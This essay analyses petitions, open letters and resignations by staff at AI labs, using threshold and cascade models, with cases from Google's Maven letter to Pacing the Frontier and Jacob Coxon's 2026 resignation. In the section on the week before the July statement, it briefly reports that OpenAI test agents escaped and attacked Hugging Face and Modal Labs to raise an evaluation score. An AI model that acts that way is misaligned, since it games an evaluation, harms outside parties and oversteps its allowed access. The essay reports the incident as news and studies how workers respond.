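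More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the next letter, in September 2024. They asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for severe harms and take reasonable precautions. Newsom vetoed the bill three weeks later.

The rise from 13 signers to over 100 in three months may not be the early part of a cascade, because the later signers were endorsing a bill, which is less of an accusation than declaring that one's employer can't be trusted. The risk also depended on where the signer worked. OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic's leaders had written in August that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, so an Anthropic employee who signed was roughly in line with the company. Comparing signing rates at the two labs would reveal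 more about thresholds than the total does, though a difference could also arise because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI.

### Google's staff and the Pentagon, twice

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyze video from drones. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the project and adopt and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The letter had about 3,100 signatures when the New York Times reported on it in April, and later about 4,000. Several people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

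Google met most of the employees' first demand and part of their second. It let the contract expire instead of canceling it, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

The Maven letter is the strongest candidate in this group for a cascade against management's wishes, because thousands of people signed it with no executive in the lead and no outside job offer. Signatures were visible on internal channels where thousands of employees regularly argued with one another, so the number of signatures could have influenced others to sign. Without a dated log of signatures, nobody can tell whether it did.

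Eight years later the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" permission for the same two uses. The employees did not ask the companies to give up existing work.

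Unusually, the signers described their letter as a way to coordinate. They accused the Pentagon of exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their aim of creating "shared understanding". The letter was an attempt to create common knowledge among both employees and companies, because employees hoped that a public list of names would help two rival companies hold out together.

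Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the letter had more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI by 5:30 p.m. on Thursday, February 26. Two days later the counts were 573 and 93, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's count was the larger share of its workforce from the start, but it grew more slowly. If people had been responding to the share of their own colleagues who had signed, OpenAI's count would more likely have grown faster. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* mentions that Altman told staff on Friday that OpenAI would keep to Anthropic's limits. That may have slowed signing at OpenAI, because employees who believed him had less reason to sign.

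By Saturday, Altman had announced a deal with the Pentagon. He wrote that it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and later apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". Until then, the letter had gained over 200 names a day. The next 230 took roughly ten days, bringing the total to nearly 900 by the time of a report in Fortune (2026). A common shock would produce a burst like this, fading along with the news. But the deal had also left OpenAI's staff with little to ask for, so v may have collapsed just as a cascade was starting.

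Google's leaders made their own deal in April. By May 1 seven companies had accepted terms for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*. Neither company had been able to tell from the employees' views what the other's executives, who were negotiating with the Pentagon, would do.

A second letter, from Google employees alone, opposed their company's deal and drew about a thousand signatures, roughly 0.5% of the workforce and a tenth of the share that had signed over Maven. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, collected explanations for the drop from current and former staff. They said layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs, which raises L. They also said other companies had already accepted the same terms, so a refusal by Google would achieve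 less, which lowers v. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the letter.

The last two explanations concern what people could see. An employee with a threshold of 500 will not sign a letter with 600 names if they haven't heard about it. So the fall from 5% to 0.5% could have happened even if opinions and thresholds had stayed the same, although opinions, thresholds and visibility probably all changed.

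### Anonymity, verification and delayed release

Organizers have little influence over how strongly people feel, but they can change the risk of signing and what others learn from a signature. Anonymous signers risk little beyond a leak, but they give named signers less protection. If all 93 OpenAI signers of the 2026 letter had given their names, the next named signer's risk of punishment would have been about 10% under the earlier formula, 10/(10 + n). If half were anonymous, only about 46 names offered protection, and the risk was about 18%.

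Anonymity can therefore increase the total number of signatures while discouraging named ones. Some people who would have signed openly will sign anonymously if they can, which leaves the remaining named signers more exposed. Whether anonymity is worth allowing depends on the letter's purpose. A total may be enough to show a governor that lab employees support a bill, but management has less reason to fear a walkout if the signers won't tell one another who they are.

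An anonymous signature carries weight only if readers believe a real employee is behind it, so someone has to verify it. The organizers of the 2026 letter, who did not work for any AI company, verified that every signer was a current employee. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety emailed signers at their work addresses and also decided whose names were notable enough to publish. Both steps took days at the busiest time. In a threshold model, such a delay lengthens each round, because no one can be encouraged by a signature before it appears. If interest fades quickly, a letter can stall even though enough people were willing to sign. A confirmation sent to a work address also leaves a record on the employer's systems, which gives a nervous employee a good reason not to finish signing.

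Organizers can also collect names privately and publish only when they have enough. Suppose 50 employees would each sign only if at least 30 others did, and no one else would sign with fewer. An open list would stay empty because no one would sign first. If the organizers promise to publish only with at least 31 names, all 50 can sign, because none will be named publicly with fewer than 30 others.

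An open list can reach K names only if the group passes Macy and Evtushenko's test at every value of L from 0 to K − 1. With delayed release, the group has to pass only at K − 1, and no one except the organizers has to go first. The extinction statement and the SB 1047 letter both appeared with many names already attached. The OpenAI letter had about 505 names when it became public, apparently through a leak.

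Delaying the release of names helps employees who are afraid to sign more than those who are unsure whether they should, because employees who want to know what respected colleagues think before deciding can't find out from a hidden list. Signers also have to trust the organizers with their names, since a leak at ten signatures would expose those ten people as early signers, which they had tried to avoid.

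Withholding a letter until it has a minimum number of signatures also makes letters harder to study. A list of 100 names published all at once doesn't show who was waiting for whom to sign, and letters that never reached their minimum leave no public trace.

### Did larger letters succeed more often?

Among the five letters in the table that made demands, the number of signatures was a poor predictor of success. The letter with about 4,000 signatures succeeded at Google in 2018, but one with nearly 1,000 failed to keep either company to its position in 2026. A letter signed by 747 people, 97% of staff, brought back a chief executive. More than 100 signers did not persuade the governor, while 13 got part of what they wanted, after a delay and with help from many other people. The share of staff who signed was a slightly better predictor, since the two letters with the largest shares were the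 two clear successes. But five cases are very few, and the 97% share was exceptional for reasons that also made success likely.

What the target stood to lose seems to matter more. OpenAI's directors faced losing almost all their employees to a named company that was ready to hire them. In 2018, Google's managers told staff that the Maven contract was worth only $9 million, although internal emails show they hoped for much more. Losing engineers in a tight labor market could easily have cost Google more than $9 million. In 2026, Google's leaders could see what would follow if they sided with their employees against the Pentagon, which had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a "supply chain risk".

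Research on tech workers is consistent with this but doesn't test it directly. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers reported in American newspapers up to March 2025. Petitions and other quiet internal protests made up 22%, the same share as anonymous leaks. Abdalla argues that successes have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and partly because they now sign contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. Such a clause lowers v for every employee, since even a very large petition can't get the company out of the deal.

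Abdalla sorted the actions by type, cause and date, which doesn't show whether bigger petitions succeed more often. Newspapers also choose what to cover, as he acknowledges, and a petition with 30 names is more likely to make the news if it worked. Even a reliable correlation between size and success would be hard to interpret, because employees are more willing to sign when they expect to win. A demand that management was already inclined to grant could attract thousands of signatures that made no difference to the result.

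## Why did over 1,100 lab employees sign in July 2026?

In June 2024, Neel Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign *A Right to Warn* under his own name. On July 28, 2026, he was one of 867 named signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, and another 267 signed anonymously. The new statement was mild, senior executives signed it, and two of the labs endorsed it. Most of the signers had also joined before the public could see the list. These facts could explain the rise more simply than a two-year cascade in which each letter made the next one safer to sign, though a cascade is also possible.

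### One request, addressed to Washington

The signers' only request was that the US government support international work on tools, for engineers and governments, "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society might need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has built the means to coordinate a slowdown. The signers did not call for an immediate slowdown or ask anything of their employers.

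A launch-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list has 1,134 signers. Nearly half worked at Anthropic (533), and most of the others worked at OpenAI (330), Google (191) or Meta (62). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, along with many engineers and a few recruiters and salespeople.

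In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, the home of Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, was the only company conspicuously missing. SpaceX had fired the organizers of an employee letter in 2022, so a high risk of punishment could explain its absence. The organizers of the 2026 letter may also have known few people there.

### How the names were gathered

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the statement, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. There seems to be no public account of when they began, how they approached employees, or how they verified signers' employers. It is also unclear whether people could see before the launch who else had signed.

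*We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, expresses regret at not having signed because of a vacation "at the time it was circulating". This suggests that the drive for signatures was fairly short, although the website kept accepting names after the launch. An OpenAI employee who posts online as Roon reported signing under a real name, which the organizers replaced with the pseudonym, so they were at least editing the list by hand.

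Outsiders can't tell who signed before whom, because the list has no dates and the order of names doesn't help. The launch-day copy begins with executives and well-known researchers, moves back and forth between companies, and has most of the anonymous signers at the bottom.

### The incident a week earlier

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had escaped. They had attacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its testing. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

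News like this reaches every lab at once, so it could have acted as a common shock. The week between the disclosure and the launch was long enough to gather signatures, given that OpenAI's staff collected 505 in a single night in 2023.

But few of the signers' 70 public comments on the launch-day list mention the incident. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". Most of the other comments are about the speed of AI progress and the race between companies, which had worried people for longer. On June 4, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher, who guessed that many signers felt a general unease with several causes.

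The incident may therefore explain how quickly the list filled but not why it was started. Signing dates could help settle this if the organizers recorded them, because the disclosure can't have prompted anyone who signed before July 21. However, some OpenAI employees may have known about the attack before the public did.

### Before and after the launch

The number of signatures grew quickly for two days after the launch and then slowed.

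| Date | Signatures | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| July 28, launch day | 1,134 | |
| July 29 | 1,224 | 90 |
| July 30, morning | 1,293 | 69 |
| August 2 | 1,324 | 31 |

The first count comes from Stan, the second from Mowshowitz, the third from Notebookcheck and the last from the programmer Simon Willison. In early September the count was still usually given as "over 1,300".

About 86% of the people who had signed by August 2 were on the list by the end of launch day. Some of them may have signed in the first few hours after publication, but the website described the statement as coming from "over 1000 employees". If only 1,000 had signed before publication, they would still make up three quarters of the August total, and the public tally can't have influenced them.

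The public count did not influence many others either. By the end of July 28, any lab employee could see that over a thousand people had signed, including a chief executive and three chief scientists. Anyone who had been waiting for a few hundred colleagues to go first could now sign, but only 190 more people did in the next five days, and the rate fell from 90 a day to about ten. In February, by contrast, the public count on "We Will Not Be Divided" more than tripled in two days.

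A public cascade is therefore a poor explanation for the July total. The organizers may already have reached most people willing to sign. Others may have agreed with the statement but thought their names would add little to a list of 1,134.

A private cascade is still possible. If employees could see who had signed before July 28, or heard it from colleagues, each signature could have encouraged the next, and signatures should have clustered by team. If the organizers kept the list hidden, they were using delayed release, which makes a cascade unnecessary. Or each person may have received an email, agreed with it and signed without caring who else had. All three explanations would have produced the same list on launch day.

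### What share of staff signed?

Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, estimated on the evening of July 28 that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. The table shows these estimates alongside each company's public position and the launch-day list.

| Company | Response at launch | Signers | Anonymous | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
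| Anthropic | Endorsed the statement | 533 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | Endorsed the statement | 330 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | No immediate reply to reporters | 191 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | Declined to comment | 62 | 18% | No estimate |

Trask took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn, which is a rough guide because some people never create a profile, some still list an old employer, and contractors may list a company that does not employ them. He counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which also finds the name in job titles and comments.

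The Google figure is the least reliable. Trask divided 199 signers by 10,219 people, a plausible headcount for DeepMind. But the signers include Google employees outside DeepMind, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Google as a whole employs roughly 200,000 people, so 199 signers are about 0.1% of the company.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more certain, because LinkedIn would have to be missing two thirds of Anthropic's staff for the two shares to be equal. The reason for the lead is much harder to establish. Anthropic may attract more people who worry about AI, or its employees may have influenced one another more. A single total for each company can't show which, because of the reflection problem.

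Mowshowitz also noticed that the organizers seemed to have focused on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed. If the organizers did focus on senior people, the percentages partly reflect whom they asked. We can't infer anything about an engineer's threshold from a missing signature if the engineer was never asked to sign.

### Is signing costly if the company approves?

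When a company supports a statement, the chance of punishment, q in the inequality v > L·q(n), is close to zero for every n. Anyone for whom the value of signing, v, is above zero will then sign, whether they are the first or the thousandth, and everyone else will never sign. Hardly anyone's choice depends on how many others have signed, so there is little for a threshold model to explain.

Anthropic was probably close to this, since its chief executive signed and the company had argued for much the same thing in June. OpenAI was only slightly further from it. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies responded to the statement with support, and that Altman suggested in a podcast released the same day that the pace of AI development might have to be controlled.

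The formal endorsements came too late to explain most of the signatures, since Notebookcheck reports that they came after the statement went live. Employees could still have expected approval. Altman told reporters on July 29 that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and a company that helped write a petition is unlikely to punish people for signing it. But a later report, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), says he credited OpenAI researchers, which is weaker evidence of approval because researchers can help write a petition without their company's permission.

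Company approval also makes a signature less informative. In the earlier example, a capabilities leader's signature raised a reader's estimate of the danger from 50% to 91%. Suppose instead that the company approves, and the leader has a 60% chance of signing if the danger is real and 30% if it is not. The signature then raises the estimate only to 67%, because the leader might well have signed even if the danger were not real. Nicholas Joseph, who runs the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, both signed. Their signatures would have been more informative if their companies had opposed the statement.

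Signing still had personal drawbacks, even at the labs that approved. At Anthropic, 128 people signed anonymously, although their chief executive was on the list. They may have signed before they knew he would, or may have been concerned about future employers and strangers on the internet. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed by name, expected the decision to upset "accelerationist followers", meaning people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

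About 90% of Anthropic's staff did not sign, even though signing seemed to carry little risk. Fear of the company is a poor explanation for this. Presumably some employees disagreed, some were away or never asked, and some did not think one more name was worth the trouble. When v is also small, removing the risk of punishment does not bring participation close to 100%.

Meta is the best place to look for employees who risked their standing at work by signing. On the day of the launch, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opposing vision in which AI is safest when everyone has it. Axios summarizes his argument as a defense against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. He could easily see an international system for pacing AI as that kind of future. Yet 62 Meta employees signed, only 11 of them anonymously, a smaller share than at Anthropic.

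This could mean that signing was safe at Meta too, perhaps because its chief scientist and a vice president of AI research had signed. It could also mean that employees who were afraid did not sign at all, even anonymously. At Google, where staff had blamed layoffs for weak support for an earlier letter, 35% of signers were anonymous. That is consistent with greater fear of the employer, but the list includes only people who signed, so it doesn't show how many others were too afraid to.

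A personal comment could be riskier than a signature, since signing the statement did not require anyone to accuse their employer. In a named comment, Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and added that these dynamics make catastrophe more likely.

### Did the mild wording go too far?

Mowshowitz credited the number of signatures largely to the drafting. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action, chose the word "pace" over "pause" or "stop", and did not spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed now, or ever.

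The signers used that freedom. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. The total counts all three signatures equally, despite these differences.

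Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the statement but thought it was "softpedaling". It opens by calling a good future possible but not guaranteed, which he found a strange way to describe a technology that some experts give a 90% chance of destroying civilization. Engineers who disagreed that badly about a bridge, he argued, would close it. He also objected to the phrase "emerging risks", because a reader might take it to mean models that break out of test environments when a signer meant machines that replace humanity. He doubted that "security measures" could hold back an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and would have preferred to name "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

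Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft and preferred Soares's version of the request. But he thought the word "stop" would have lost the statement many signatures, and that the ambiguity about risks was deliberate and right. He reasoned that security measures were necessary even if they might not be enough, and that people who accept this can be shown later that more is needed. He considered the statement the best available compromise between saying more and getting more important people to sign.

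Soares and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about what a statement is for. A text that hides the difference between Carroll and Hadfield is a poor way to tell the public how worried insiders are, but that difference matters less if the aim is to show a government that a specific policy has wide support inside the labs. Mowshowitz's claim about the lost signatures is plausible but untested, because nobody circulated a stronger version.

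Some evidence suggests that strong believers accepted the trade knowingly. Mowshowitz's follow-up post, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, includes a comment from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. He still thought the statement was probably close to the best that such a broad group could agree on. Someone who saw only his signature would greatly underestimate his concern.

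The request can also be misread as a call for an immediate pause. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". The phrase fairly describes the tools in the request, but many of the signers did not want to use them yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

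### What the signers learned about one another

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason for signing that did not depend on persuading the US government. He also hoped the labs would begin designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the government was involved.

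Others had similar motives. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown and thought that simply showing broad agreement was useful. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people at every lab and in both the United States and China could see that "the rest of us also think we need to slow this down".

This motive does not require a cascade among the signers. People who want to create common knowledge can sign privately and in any order, and their views become common knowledge when the organizers publish the list. Any effect on thresholds would then appear in what employees and labs did afterwards, including the endorsements by lab leaders in September. An employee who had thought she was the only worried person on a product team could now look up her colleagues' names. An executive at OpenAI could see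 that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed, and know that Amodei could see the names from OpenAI.

The view that became common knowledge was narrower than Klingner hoped, though. The signers agreed that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. In his comment, Klingner treats them as agreeing that development needs to slow down, which Hadfield, for one, had said he did not yet believe. An employee deciding whether to refuse work on a new model would need to know how many colleagues would also refuse, and 1,134 signatures on a request to the government do not show that.

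## Do resignations start cascades or prevent them?

An employee gives up far more by resigning than by signing a petition, so colleagues may take a resignation more seriously. But resigning also removes the employee from the lab. People worried enough to quit would often have been quick to sign, speak out or refuse work, so colleagues who were waiting for someone else to act first may have nobody to follow.

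### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a worsening organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. He began with Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though trucks were taking their business. Hirschman concluded that the competition was partly to blame. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and the railways could survive without them because the state covered the railways' losses.

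Hirschman later argued that exit can also strengthen voice. In a 1993 essay on East Germany, he described how the regime's critics had moved to the West for decades, which kept the opposition at home weak. But in 1989 the sudden flight of thousands of people showed those who remained that the government was losing control and helped bring them onto the streets, where some chanted "We're staying here."

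A person can also leave to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Someone who has left can't be fired, so a person with a high threshold for speaking at work may speak alone after resigning. In that case the lab hasn't lost a first mover, because the person would have kept quiet as an employee.

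### An early departure and a later shock

Suppose a lab has ten employees who might criticize it in public, one at each threshold from 1 to 10. Nobody has a threshold of zero, so nobody speaks. Then a shock, such as a dangerous incident, lowers every threshold by one. The thresholds now run from 0 to 9, so one person speaks unprompted and the other nine follow.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 had quietly resigned a month before the incident. The other nine have thresholds from 2 to 10, which the shock lowers to between 1 and 9. Each still needs at least one other person to speak first, so nobody speaks. One departure has cut the number of critics from ten to zero, and management may conclude that the incident didn't bother anyone.

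The result is different if colleagues still count the person who left. If they treat the resignation as one act of criticism, the count starts at 1, and after the shock all nine speak. If the resignation impresses them as much as two colleagues speaking out, they don't need the shock. A count of 2 is enough for the person with threshold 2 to speak, and that person's criticism is then enough for the next.

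| What the person with threshold 1 does | How many acts colleagues count it as | Number who speak without a shock | Number who speak after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | – | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | 2 | 9 | 9 |

A quiet departure by someone less willing to speak out disrupts the cascade less. If the person with threshold 5 leaves before the shock, four people still speak, but the cascade stops there because the next person needs to see five others speak first.

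How much a resignation encourages colleagues to speak up depends on what is keeping them quiet. If they fear dismissal, it may have no effect, because a colleague's departure doesn't make speaking up any safer. If they are unsure how serious the danger is, it may influence them more than one ordinary act of protest would, since few people give up a job at a frontier lab over a worry they don't hold. The effect probably also fades, because at a lab that is hiring quickly, many of the people present when an incident happens will never have met someone who left a year earlier.

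The example also assumes that the lab doesn't replace the person who left. A new employee with an equally low threshold would restore the original result, though a lab that has just lost a critic may prefer to hire someone less worried.

### The departures from OpenAI

*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) explains that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, where they believed their colleagues paid too little attention to safety. Because they left as a group, each gave up less influence than a lone researcher would have, and they could continue the same work together.

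OpenAI lost several senior critics when Anthropic's founders left. Some of them might have sided with the board against Sam Altman in November 2023 if they had stayed. If 20 more people had refused to sign the staff letter, the share who signed would only have fallen from 97% to about 95%, but hesitant colleagues might have followed a few respected holdouts.

The founders also gave worried researchers somewhere else to work. The American Bazaar notes that Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, now leads safety research at Anthropic. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. This sorting may be one reason why, by Andrew Trask's estimates, the share of staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. It makes a cascade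 easier to start at Anthropic and harder to start at OpenAI. The sorting also gave OpenAI a strong competitor, which may have made both companies less willing to slow down.

Leike's departure in May 2024 was part of a cluster. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within hours. Platformer reported that a handful of other safety employees left too. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

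Some of the people involved described separate decisions, although the timing suggests a cascade. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, wrote that she had decided independently and resigned a few hours before hearing about Sutskever and Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune in August that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought they had given up one at a time, without coordinating. Shared disappointment with an employer could empty a team even if no resignation influenced another.

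Losing almost half of that group should have made later protest at OpenAI harder. In June 2024, only four current employees signed *A Right to Warn*, all anonymously. But two years later, 330 OpenAI employees were on the launch-day list of *Pacing the Frontier*, so either the effect didn't last or other changes outweighed it. The company had since hired people willing to press it on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the three researchers it fired in October 2026, were working elsewhere in mid-2025.

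### One week in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter. Two days later, Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent people who left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI that week.

Their reasons had little in common. Sharma, who planned to study poetry, wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising plans, as CNN (2026) reported. A newspaper essay usually takes more than two days to write and publish, so Sharma's letter is unlikely to have prompted hers. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, had left OpenAI the previous September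 because he believed the company was becoming reluctant to publish research critical of AI.

Sharma's letter was also hard for colleagues to act on. It contained no specific request to Anthropic, so an employee who agreed with all of it would not have known what to demand.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept going because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

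Coxon worried more about where the race would lead than about Anthropic's conduct so far. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners yet. He expected competition to change that. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he thought the summer's incidents had made it more viable for American labs to agree to slow down, though he doubted that the United States was on course to prevent a global race.

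Several facts made his resignation persuasive. He had worked on making models more capable, so his alarm was less predictable than a safety researcher's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry. That made it harder to dismiss his post as publicity for a new venture, a motive that Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* attributes to some people who resign. He kept his equity in OpenAI, but he had criticized OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic.

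He ended with an appeal to other lab researchers, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call to follow his lead, but an employee can call for different conditions without resigning, as the colleagues who answered him in public did.

### Colleagues who spoke and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, as writing that more senior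 employees were generally more concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The three supported Coxon's description of the danger more clearly than his accusation. An employee can believe without contradiction both that the technology may kill everyone and that Anthropic is handling it as well as any company could. Hubinger seems to hold roughly this view.

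Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon, so we can be fairly sure that he influenced when they spoke, which we can't say about most of the July signatures. It is less clear that he brought them to their thresholds. Newton points out that Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, so he was already a first mover. Public worry also predated Coxon's post. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

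The support soon spread beyond Anthropic. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a CNN report that dozens of people in the industry had publicly backed Coxon. Those who voiced concern included Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind and a safety researcher at OpenAI who called for companies to slow down. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report on how Anthropic's staff reacted in an internal chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had made public what they had all been saying.

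If that employee was right, Anthropic's staff had been open with one another about their fears and more guarded with outsiders. Coxon himself wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language for the press. His post may therefore have changed few opinions inside the company but made it easier for staff to repeat them outside.

### Did anyone else leave?

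There seems to be no public report of anyone resigning because Coxon did. A former Google DeepMind researcher issued a similar warning about a week later, but that doesn't show that Coxon prompted the researcher to leave. In early October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described Coxon's supporters at Anthropic as still working there. Some people may have left quietly or been planning to leave later.

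Speaking and leaving have separate thresholds, and Coxon's act could count toward both. The chance of being punished for speaking, q, was probably low at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Leaving was expensive however many others left. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to go public as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees with unvested equity had an unusually strong reason to wait, so the lack of resignations that autumn is weak evidence about how many people wanted to leave.

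Money may not be the main reason people stay, though. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance that humanity survives. Staying is consistent with that if he thinks resigning would improve the odds by much less than 1%, or make them worse.

So Coxon's exit encouraged others to speak up but, as far as anyone can tell, not to leave. We can't tell from the public record whether the people who spoke were following one another. If each of them was responding directly to Coxon, nobody needed to wait for a certain number of colleagues to speak first.

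### Why this post and not earlier ones

Coxon's post reached a far larger audience than earlier resignations had.

| Post | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | More than 170 million in about ten days |
| Hubinger's reply to Coxon | 41 million |

The post got most of its views quickly, with over 115 million by the day after it appeared and 159 million a day later, when Newton wrote about it. Few of those readers worked at a lab. Almost everyone at Anthropic would probably have heard about the resignation even if only a million people had seen the post, so the extra views mattered to employees mainly because they made politicians and executives more likely to respond.

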